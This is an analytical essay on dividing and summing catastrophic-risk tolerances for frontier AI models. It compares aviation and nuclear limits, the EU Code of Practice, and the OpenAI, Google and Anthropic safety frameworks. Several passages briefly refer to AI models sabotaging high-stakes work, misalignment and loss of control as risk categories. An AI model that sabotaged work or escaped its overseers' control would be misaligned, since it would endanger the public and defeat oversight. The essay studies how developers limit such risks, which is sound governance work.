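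The FAA does not treat these numbers as goals for the accident rate, and meeting them is not enough for certification. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must also use judgment and look for shared causes of failure. The agency has kept the figures since Concorde because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe. That record supports the rules as a whole, but it doesn't show that 100 was the right number.

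An AI developer could still borrow the idea of assuming more hazards than it has found. The aircraft target assumes 100 catastrophic conditions, so if engineers find only 60, 40% of the target remains for any they overlooked. The invented AI developer has left no such room, because its four domain limits of 5 in 10,000 add up to twice its entire tolerance.

### Nuclear limits on each event and on the total

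Designers of advanced reactors in the United States can use a method that limits both single events and their total. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, set it out in NEI 18-04, and the NRC endorsed it in Regulatory Guide 1.233. Analysts estimate how often each event would happen and the radiation dose it would give someone at the edge of the site. They then compare the result with a target that permits larger doses from rarer events:

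| Frequency of the event (per plant-year) | Target dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 rem |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25 rem |
| 5 in 10 million | 750 rem |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 750 rem received over a short time is usually fatal. The target resembles a frequency-severity curve, but analysts compare events with it one at a time. The NRC considers it a reference for judging safety margins, not a strict boundary between acceptable and unacceptable events.

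The method then sets three limits for all the events together:

- Doses above 0.1 rem at the site boundary should happen no more than once per plant-year.
- The average risk of an early death from radiation for people within a mile of the site should not exceed 5 in 10 million per plant-year.
- The average risk of a later death from cancer for people within ten miles should not exceed 2 in a million per plant-year.

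Suppose two possible accidents each have a frequency of 5 in 10 million a year and a dose at the boundary just under 750 rem. Each would kill 60% of the people within a mile. Each meets its own target and adds 3 in 10 million to the average neighbour's annual risk of an early death. Together they add 6 in 10 million, which is over the limit.

Britain also has figures for both. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a survey of safety limits across industries, lists the doses that a nuclear accident may cause outside the site. The limit is 1 millisievert (0.1 rem) if the initial fault happens more than once in 1,000 years, 10 if it happens between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 if it is rarer. Koessler and colleagues report that a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable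 below 1 in a million. Between those figures, British practice is to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. According to Behrens and Özcan, this principle matters more in Britain than the numbers do, and the regulator judges each plant individually.

The hypothetical AI developer could do the same by keeping its limit of 5 for each domain and also checking the total against 10. The domain limits would stop any one hazard from taking up most of the tolerance, and they wouldn't need to add up to 10. But if the developer wants each team to know in advance how much risk it may use, it has to divide the 10 among the teams.

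### Four ways to divide a tolerance of 10 in 10,000

The model's risks are 4 in cyber, 4 in biological and chemical weapons, 3 in loss of control and 2 in manipulation, so the developer has to remove at least 3 from the total of 13. Suppose removing 1 in 10,000 costs $10 million in biology, $20 million in loss of control and $5 million in manipulation. In cyber, the first two units cost $2 million each and any more cost $8 million each. These invented costs make it possible to compare four methods:

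| Method | Cyber limit | Biology limit | Control limit | Manipulation limit | Risk afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | $28 million |
| Lowest cost | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 10 | $9 million |
| Share of benefits | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 9 | $47.5 million |
| Reserve of 2, then equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | $44 million |

Equal shares are easy to explain and hard for any team to game. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the same limit for different risks can lead to consistent use of safety resources. Equal limits are consistent in that no domain gets more lenient treatment, but in this example the developer spends $10 million to remove 0.5 of risk from loss of control when it could remove more risk elsewhere for less money. Meanwhile, the manipulation team leaves 0.5 of its share unused. If it could transfer that 0.5 to the loss-of-control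 team, the cost would fall to $18 million and the total risk would be exactly 10.

The cheapest method is to keep removing risk wherever the next reduction costs least. Here the developer removes 2 from cyber and 1 from manipulation. If the estimates are good, this gives the largest reduction in expected catastrophes for a given budget. But the hazards that are hardest to control get the largest allowances. A biology team could protect its limit of 4 by exaggerating the cost of better safeguards, and it would have little reason to look for cheaper ones.

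Dividing the tolerance in proportion to benefit allows more risk from abilities that people value more. In the third row, the developer attributes 50% of the model's benefits to cyber abilities, 30% to biology, 15% to the ability to work independently and 5% to persuasion. These shares are hard to defend, because a coding assistant may need several of these abilities at once. The benefits are also hard to measure. Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, using company revenue to represent the benefit. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. In addition, the people who benefit from a model are not always the people it endangers.

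A developer can combine a reserve with any of the other methods. The reserve covers unlisted hazards and leaves some room if a domain's risk turns out higher than expected after deployment. In the example, adding a reserve of 2 to equal shares costs an extra $16 million. The developer should decide beforehand who may approve use of the reserve and on what evidence. Otherwise, the team with the worst result will probably ask for it just before the launch.

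No method is best in every case. For harms of the same kind, low cost is a strong reason to make the cheap reductions first and initially leave the third and fourth columns of the table unchanged. The existing ceiling of 5 per domain would limit how uneven the result could be.

### Budgets for data, hardware and models

A developer can also divide the tolerance by where the risk comes from. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, proposed a system that monitors a deployed AI system and tries to keep its risk within a budget. They define risk as expected harm and divide the budget among three components:

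total budget = dataset budget + hardware budget + model budget

CENTRY observes the AI system's inputs and outputs without access to its internal workings. When behaviour differs from what it predicted, it estimates which component is likely to be responsible. It can then intervene, for example by restricting a dataset or the available computing power. The aim is to satisfy:

P(every component stays within its budget for the next T steps) ≥ 1 − δ

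Here δ is the accepted chance that at least one component goes over its budget. The total budget is the sum of the three component budgets, so a system that meets all three also meets the total, provided that its risk is the sum of its components' risks. Banerjee and Raju treat that sum as a practical approximation, since the components can interact.

The separate budgets are stricter than the total budget. Suppose the budgets are 3 for datasets, 2 for hardware and 5 for the model, and the current risks are 1, 1 and 6. The total risk of 8 is within the total budget of 10, but CENTRY would still try to reduce the model's risk because it exceeds 5.

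These components differ from hazard domains, since a flaw in the model could raise the risks in cyber, biology and loss of control together. The invented developer could divide its total of 13 among four domains, or among components, with perhaps 2 from datasets, 1 from hardware and 10 from the model. Adding both lists would count every risk twice. Dividing by component is more useful for deciding what to fix, while dividing by domain shows which harms to expect.

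CENTRY takes the budgets as given, so somebody still has to choose them. Its guarantees also require well-calibrated estimates of the chance of going over budget. Developers can check such estimates for frequent, minor failures, but they have no record of catastrophes to check them against.

### Numerical tolerances for AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by a model's capabilities instead of by the probability of harm. The same year, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They recommended that companies start experimenting with such limits but did not propose a figure themselves.

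Buhl and colleagues' 2024 sketch of a safety case used a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for an event with at least 1,000 deaths, which is 10,000 times stricter than the invented developer's tolerance. Limits in other industries vary even more. Koessler and colleagues cite British and Swiss limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under the British limits on transporting dangerous substances, 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Under the Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, 1 in a billion is unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion is acceptable. A developer copying an established limit could therefore find support for very different numbers.

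Zamalloa-Chion argued in 2025 that people who accept a sizeable chance of human extinction from AI are accepting far more risk than the standards that protect individual lives allow. One American building standard, for example, sets a target probability of about 1 in 10 million a year for the sudden and widespread structural failure of a building such as a hospital. Zamalloa-Chion thinks the tolerance for AI should be considerably lower than for the collapse of a skyscraper, but does not give a number.

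The comparison is persuasive about extinction, since no building failure could kill everyone. For smaller catastrophes, its persuasiveness depends on whether we count the risk from one building or from many. The target applies to one building, and a country with 10,000 such buildings could have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collapse each year. That equals the invented developer's tolerance for one AI model, which people may use all over the world.

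More recent proposals have tried to tie limits to measurable harm. For example, Anterola and colleagues in 2026 compared the expected damage from AI-enabled cybercrime with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. That law specifies how severe a catastrophe has to be, but not what probability of one is acceptable.

### Should developers use a number?

A numerical tolerance refers directly to the harm that people want to avoid, while a capability threshold may be too strict in one domain and too lenient in another. Koessler and colleagues add that setting the number in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that its model's risk is acceptable. The tolerance also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

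Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about potential attackers. A very low tolerance makes this problem worse. If an unsound safety argument means a risk of 1% a year, as in the earlier example, the invented developer would need more than 99.999% confidence in each of its four arguments to meet the limit of 1 in 10 million. Zamalloa-Chion, who favours strict limits, also worries that regulators could end up asking for fake low probabilities.

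A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and giving each only one step of a scenario, such as acquiring a biological agent or releasing it. This makes it harder for an assessor to aim for a particular total. But the steps are often connected, and an assessor who sees only one may not know how success at the others would change its probability.

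Another objection is that choosing a tolerance means putting a value on human lives and future generations, and people disagree about both. This disagreement is a reason for governments to help set the number, as Behrens and Özcan found they commonly do in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine. It is a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether, because a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk on everyone's behalf.

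In 2024, Koessler and colleagues concluded that companies should use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and should rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. This is still sensible where risk estimates are as weak as they are for biological weapons, but it requires the developer to set the thresholds for all domains from one overall tolerance. If four teams each set a threshold from their own limit of 5 in 10,000, the thresholds could all look cautious and still permit a total risk of 20 in 10,000.

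## How AI developers and regulators judge the total, and which decision rules are available

The European Union expects developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to judge the total risk as well as each separate risk. Its voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that covers the severe harms such models could cause, which the Code calls "systemic risk". The lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

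### What Measure 4.1 requires

Under Measure 4.1, a developer that signs the Code must first define measurable "tiers" for each risk separately. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The developer must then describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable.

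The measure mentions the overall risk three times but sets no tier, limit or formula for it. The more convincing reading is that the overall risk needs its own judgment. A narrower reading, that the overall risk is acceptable whenever each separate risk is, has some support in the text, which tells developers to apply their criteria to each risk and to draw conclusions about both the separate risks and the overall risk from that. But this reading would make the mention of overall risk redundant. The Code's recitals also call for interpreting it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a model that passes on four separate risks can still have a total risk of 13 in 10,000. Even on the narrow reading, a developer has to justify inferring that the overall risk is acceptable from the separate results, for instance by showing that its separate limits add up to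 no more than a stated tolerance.

That is hard to show with the estimates the Code allows. Under Measure 3.4, developers estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can express the result as a score such as "moderate", a cell in a risk matrix, or a range of percentages and euros, and they don't have to use the same format for every risk. A developer could call its biological risk "moderate" and give its cyber risk in euros, and it then couldn't add the two under Measure 4.1.

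By contrast, assessors following the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure consider risks "individually and in total". That wording rules out the narrow reading, because it makes the total a separate thing to assess. But it doesn't specify how to judge the total, and an assessor with four verbal ratings would find that just as hard as a developer that had signed the Code.

### Safety margins for each risk and for the total

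The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for three sources of error. The risk may change, for example because the model improves after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because the tests did not reveal everything the model can do. Safeguards may fail because someone gets around them or switches them off. Developers should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

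Anthropic had two of these problems in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company disclosed in August that its classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. It also downgraded the verdict it had published in February. The inactive safeguard and the overly favourable earlier assessment are each a reason for a larger margin next time. The disclosure also counts in Anthropic's favour. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the report partly because the company had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

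The Code describes a margin appropriate for each risk, but such margins may not keep the total within tolerance. Suppose the invented developer keeps a 20% margin in every domain, which lowers each working limit from 5 to 4 in 10,000. The model's risks of 4, 4, 3 and 2 still pass, although they add up to 13, which is above the overall tolerance of 10. A 20% margin on the overall tolerance would lower it to 8, and the model would exceed it by 5 instead of 3.

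The right size for a margin on the total depends on whether the teams' errors are connected. Suppose each of the four estimates has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 1 in 10,000. Independent errors partly cancel out, and the typical error of the total is:

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 in 10,000

If all four errors have the same cause, such as testers who never saw the model's full capabilities, they add up to 4 in 10,000. A developer that added four separate margins would be right in this case, but overcautious if the errors were independent. The margin covers only errors in the listed risks, so any reserve for unlisted hazards is added separately.

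### What the developer must do next

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may develop, use or market a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable under Measure 4.1. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. Since Measure 4.1 includes the overall risk, an unacceptable total should be enough to stop a release even if every domain passes. Neither measure mentions benefits as a reason to accept a higher risk.

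The developer also has to justify its decision to the AI Office, the EU body that receives these reports. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe how it decided and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

The developer can use those conditions to catch a rise in the total risk. Suppose a model has risks of 3, 3, 2 and 1 in 10,000, which total 9. If the developer lists only conditions on individual risks, such as "the cyber risk exceeds 5", all four risks could each rise by 0.4 without meeting any condition, and the total would reach 10.6. A condition on the total would catch this. Under Measure 7.6, the developer has to update its report when something seriously undermines the justification, and normally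 at least every six months for its most capable models.

### OpenAI and Google judge one risk at a time

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises the framework that the Code requires and serves as the company's framework under California's SB 53. It covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To decide whether a residual risk is acceptable, OpenAI reviews the tiers in each category and applies safety margins. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risks exceed acceptable levels.

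The framework contains no method for combining the categories and no acceptable level for their total. It mentions a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, but only about whether a model has reached a particular threshold. The full framework, which the Code entitles the AI Office to see without redactions, may contain more.

OpenAI has part of what it would need to calculate a total. Its definition of systemic risk includes, for every category, incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also estimates probability and severity for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It could try to estimate the yearly chance of such an incident in each of these three categories and add the results. The total would leave out manipulation, because OpenAI is at an early stage of working out how to assess it and thinks monitoring after release may be more useful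 than testing beforehand. Without manipulation, the invented model's total would be 11 in 10,000 instead of 13, which is still over the tolerance.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, distinguishes "tracked" capability levels, where a model could contribute to significant harm, from "critical" levels, where the harm could be severe. Google considers a model acceptable if it reaches no level of either kind. If it reaches one, an internal governance body decides whether the safeguards have made the residual risk acceptable, but does not give that risk a number. The body can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google plans to release the model and what other public models can do.

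Google says the document includes only the safeguards needed for an acceptable risk "relative just to the specific" capability level. A model could therefore reach the tracked levels for both weapons and stealth, and get a separate approval for each, without anyone having to consider the combined risk. Google does recognise that hazards are connected, and calls the ability to do machine-learning research a cross-cutting factor that could lead to harm through misuse or misalignment. But it responds by giving that ability its own domain, levels and decision.

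Both companies still rely on capability levels to decide what is acceptable. The December 2025 evaluation of developers' frameworks gave one company a very low score for this practice.

### Anthropic's overall assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to requiring a judgment of the total. Version 3.4, in effect since July, commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports that assess the residual risk from every threat, provide an overall risk assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. These correspond to the three questions that developers should keep separate. But the policy has only one sentence about the overall assessment, which commits Anthropic to providing it.

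Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under this system. It assesses the company's activities as a whole instead of a single model. A row in its summary table has the title "Overall risk assessment", but each entry in that row covers only one threat:

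| Threat | "Overall" risk in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's report first uses "overall" to mean all the threats together near its end. Anthropic writes that the risks are low for each priority threat, that it may be speeding up AI development elsewhere with effects that are difficult to analyse, and that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society. This judgment covers several domains, but Anthropic reaches it without considering how large the risks are together. The four threats also exclude cyberattacks and manipulation. An assessment of the invented model with the same scope would miss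 6 in 10,000 of its total risk of 13 in 10,000.

In the report, Anthropic measures the harm from sabotage by how much it would raise the chance of other catastrophes, which would help put separate hazards on a common scale. If sabotage raised that chance by 50%, its expected harm would be about half that of the other catastrophes. A developer that added sabotage to a total this way would have to check that its other teams had not already counted the extra catastrophes.

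Anthropic also assesses overall risk separately from its decisions to release models. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model. When it deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, its policy calls for an analysis of that model's relevant risks but doesn't specify that the analysis must include a new judgment of total risk.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its section on misalignment builds an argument from eight claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that the company has considered enough threats. A judgment of total risk needs a completeness argument like the second claim, but this one applies only to misalignment, as does the section's "overall assessment of risk". According to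 Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

### Outside reviewers who each read one section

METR, which compared developers' policies, has reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its verdict on automated research. In November, METR reviewed the same topic in the August report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

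*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another section and is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For a full external review, Anthropic's policy explicitly allows the company to assign sections to different specialists, provided that at least one reviewer sees each section. The policy also expects reviewers to comment on the overall level of risk. Specialists are the best people to judge each domain, but unless one of them reads the whole report, no outsider can judge the total risk.

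| Developer | Judgment across domains | Who decides | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None described | The company, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | Capability tiers, then acceptable or not |
| Google | None described | An internal governance body | Capability levels, then acceptable or not |
| Anthropic | Required, and made in words | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Verbal ratings such as "very low" |

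### Four decision rules

A developer that wanted an explicit rule for the whole model could choose among four:

- **Domain rule:** deploy only if every domain is within its limit.
- **Total rule:** deploy only if the total is within the overall tolerance.
- **Double rule:** deploy only if every domain and the total are within their limits.
- **Offset rule:** accept a higher risk in one domain if equal or greater reductions elsewhere make up for it. This is the "globally at least equivalent" principle.

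The offset rule needs a baseline. Suppose the new model would replace an older one that the developer released before adopting an overall tolerance. The older model's risks are 5, 5, 2 and 2 in 10,000, for a total of 14 in 10,000. The table applies the rules to the invented model and three alternatives, with the risks in the order cyber, biology, loss of control and manipulation.

| Model | Risks (in 10,000 a year) | Total | Domain rule | Total rule | Double rule | Offset rule |
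|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 4, 4, 3, 2 | 13 | Deploy | Hold back | Hold back | Deploy |
| One large risk | 7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 8.5 | Hold back | Deploy | Hold back | Deploy |
| Moderate risks | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 9 | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
| Large risk and large total | 7, 4, 3, 2 | 16 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

The invented model passes the offset rule because its cyber and biological risks are each 1 lower than the older model's, which more than offsets its loss-of-control risk being 1 higher. It would fail if the older model's total were 9.

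A developer could also use its four limits as the starting point, so that room under one limit made up for a breach of another. The condition would then be:

(r₁ − 5) + (r₂ − 5) + (r₃ − 5) + (r₄ − 5) ≤ 0

Here r₁ to r₄ are the four risks, each expressed as a number per 10,000 a year. The condition is the same as requiring them to total no more than 20, so even the last model in the table would pass.

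### Who is responsible for the sum

The domain rule makes responsibility clear. If the cyber risk is 6 in 10,000, the cyber team has to reduce it to 5 in 10,000 or less, or the developer has to delay the release. Specialists can apply the rule without agreeing on a common scale, and it works with the capability tiers developers already have.

But if every domain passes and the total is 13, no team has failed. Each team's own risk is within the limit, and none has a reason to delay the launch over the other teams' risks, so the total goes unchecked unless someone is assigned to check it.

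Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, developers make a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management. At larger companies, this person must not also run research or product development. The executive could fill this gap by taking responsibility for the total, while the teams remain responsible for their own domains. The executive would need the authority to hold back a model even if it had passed in every domain.

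### False precision and different victims

The total rule directly addresses the chance of a catastrophe, but it can make the evidence look better than it is. When each estimate could be half or double the true risk, nobody can measure the difference between a total of 9.9, which allows release, and 10.1, which doesn't. A single figure also hides which estimates come from good data and which are guesses, and a company under pressure to launch may be tempted to lower the estimate with the least evidence.

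Defenders of the total rule can reply that separate limits have the same problem, since nobody can tell 4.9 from 5.1 either, and that four limits of 5 permit a total of 20 even if no one states it. I find this reply convincing. Uncertainty is a good reason to add a margin and publish the range beside the sum, but not to ignore the sum, because the estimates are just as uncertain without it.

Risk can also shift from some people to others without changing the total. Suppose the developer relaxes a biological safeguard and tightens a cyber one, so that the biological risk rises from 4 to 5, the cyber risk falls from 4 to 3, and the total stays at 13. The people who would die in an outbreak are probably not the ones who would die in a blackout, and they might reasonably object to bearing extra risk to make others safer.

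If both harms could strike anyone, the objection is weak, because each person faces about the same overall risk before and after the change. It is much stronger if one risk falls mainly on a particular group, such as the people of a country likely to be attacked. Separate limits for each domain only partly solve this, since a domain can stay within its limit while most of its risk falls on one group. A limit on the risk to any one person, like the one the FAA sets for rocket launches, protects such groups more directly.

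### Two checks or one

The double rule addresses both failures shown in the table, and it follows from the broader reading of Measure 4.1. It uses more than one kind of check, as the nuclear industry does when it pairs separate tests with a total.

The drawback of this rule is that it blocks more models. In the table, it blocks the model with a total of 8.5 and allows the one with a total of 9. That looks perverse to anyone who cares only about the number of catastrophes, and people who would have benefited from the blocked model lose out.

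Blocking the model with the lower total can be reasonable, because a total that depends mostly on one estimate is more sensitive to an error in that estimate. If the largest risk is really 30% higher than the team thinks, the total for the model with one large risk rises from 8.5 to 10.6, above the tolerance of 10, while the total for the model with moderate risks rises from 9 to 9.9. The domain limit therefore guards against relying too heavily on one team's work. This justifies a fairly loose limit, such as 5 when the overall tolerance is 10, but not a strict one that rejects many models with acceptable totals.

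### Replacing a riskier model

The offset rule has an advantage when the older model is still in use, because it allows an improvement from a risk of 14 to 13. Under the total rule, the developer has to hold back the model with a total of 13, and the public continues to face a risk of 14 unless the developer also withdraws the older model.

Comparing the risks of two models may also be easier than measuring either one. If the developer's method underestimates every risk by half, the true totals are 26 and 28, but the new model is still safer. The comparison is less reliable if the new model has abilities the old one lacked, because the method may be wrong about the two models in different ways.

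The offset rule sets no ceiling, so it would let the developer keep releasing models with a total of 14 indefinitely, without ever meeting the tolerance of 10. The reductions are also real only if the developer withdraws the older model, which it can't do after publishing the weights. If the older model stays available, its risk adds to the new one's, and the two together could pose a risk of up to 27 in 10,000.

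Using a competitor's model as the starting point is harder to justify, because the developer can't withdraw that model. Google's framework similarly lets Google treat weak safeguards on other public models as evidence that its own release adds little risk. The release may add little, but that doesn't reduce the total risk the public faces.

The double rule is therefore the best default for an AI developer. The offset rule makes sense as a temporary exception for replacing a riskier model, provided the developer withdraws the old model and sets a date for meeting the tolerance. If neither model is acceptable, the developer can offer neither, and the Code's provisions on withdrawal and recall would require a signatory to consider that option.

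### Checking the total without precise numbers

Many developers can't yet put a defensible number on each risk, but they can still check the total with verbal ratings if each rating has an upper limit. Suppose the invented developer defines "very low" as at most 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" as at most 4. By the union bound, the chance of a catastrophe from two "low" risks and two "very low" ones is at most:

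4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 in 10,000

The developer can turn this into a rule that no risk may be above "low" and no more than two may be above "very low". The invented model breaks the rule because all four of its risks are "low". A developer that checked only that no risk was above "low" would release it.

It helps to look at ratings together because a one-step change in several domains can change the total a great deal. Anthropic's ratings illustrate this. In February 2026 it rated the risks from sabotage, automated research and known types of weapons as "very low", qualifying two of them as "not negligible". In its September system card, it rated the risks from misalignment, automated research and known weapons as some form of "low". Under the invented definitions, the ceiling for the three risks together would have risen from 3 to 12 in 10,000, although each was still low. This is not an estimate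 of Anthropic's actual risk, because the two documents differ in scope and its words may correspond to very different probabilities.

The rule about ratings is deliberately cautious. Four risks of 1.5 in 10,000 would add up to 6 in 10,000, but all four would count as "low" and the model would fail. The developer could then ask its teams for narrower estimates, starting with the domains where better evidence is easiest to get. The upper limits need the same kind of support as any other estimate, because a risk rated "very low" could still be larger than 1 in 10,000.

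A developer can sometimes compare the total risk of two models without numbers. If a new model is no riskier than its predecessor in any domain and safer in at least one, the sum of its risks is lower. If some risks have risen and others have fallen, the developer needs to know at least roughly how large each change is.

Someone also has to read all the assessments together. A panel with members from each domain could look for safeguards that several teams rely on, scenarios that no team has covered, and estimates that would change the decision if they were wrong. For example, if the cyber and biology teams both depend on the same classifier, the panel could ask for evidence that the model would still be acceptable if that classifier failed.

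The panel's judgment works as a check only if it can lead to a refusal. The developer should therefore write down in advance what would make the total unacceptable, such as three "low" ratings or two domains whose only working safeguard is the same classifier. Without such criteria, a panel that receives four favourable assessments close to a launch date will find it hard to refuse.
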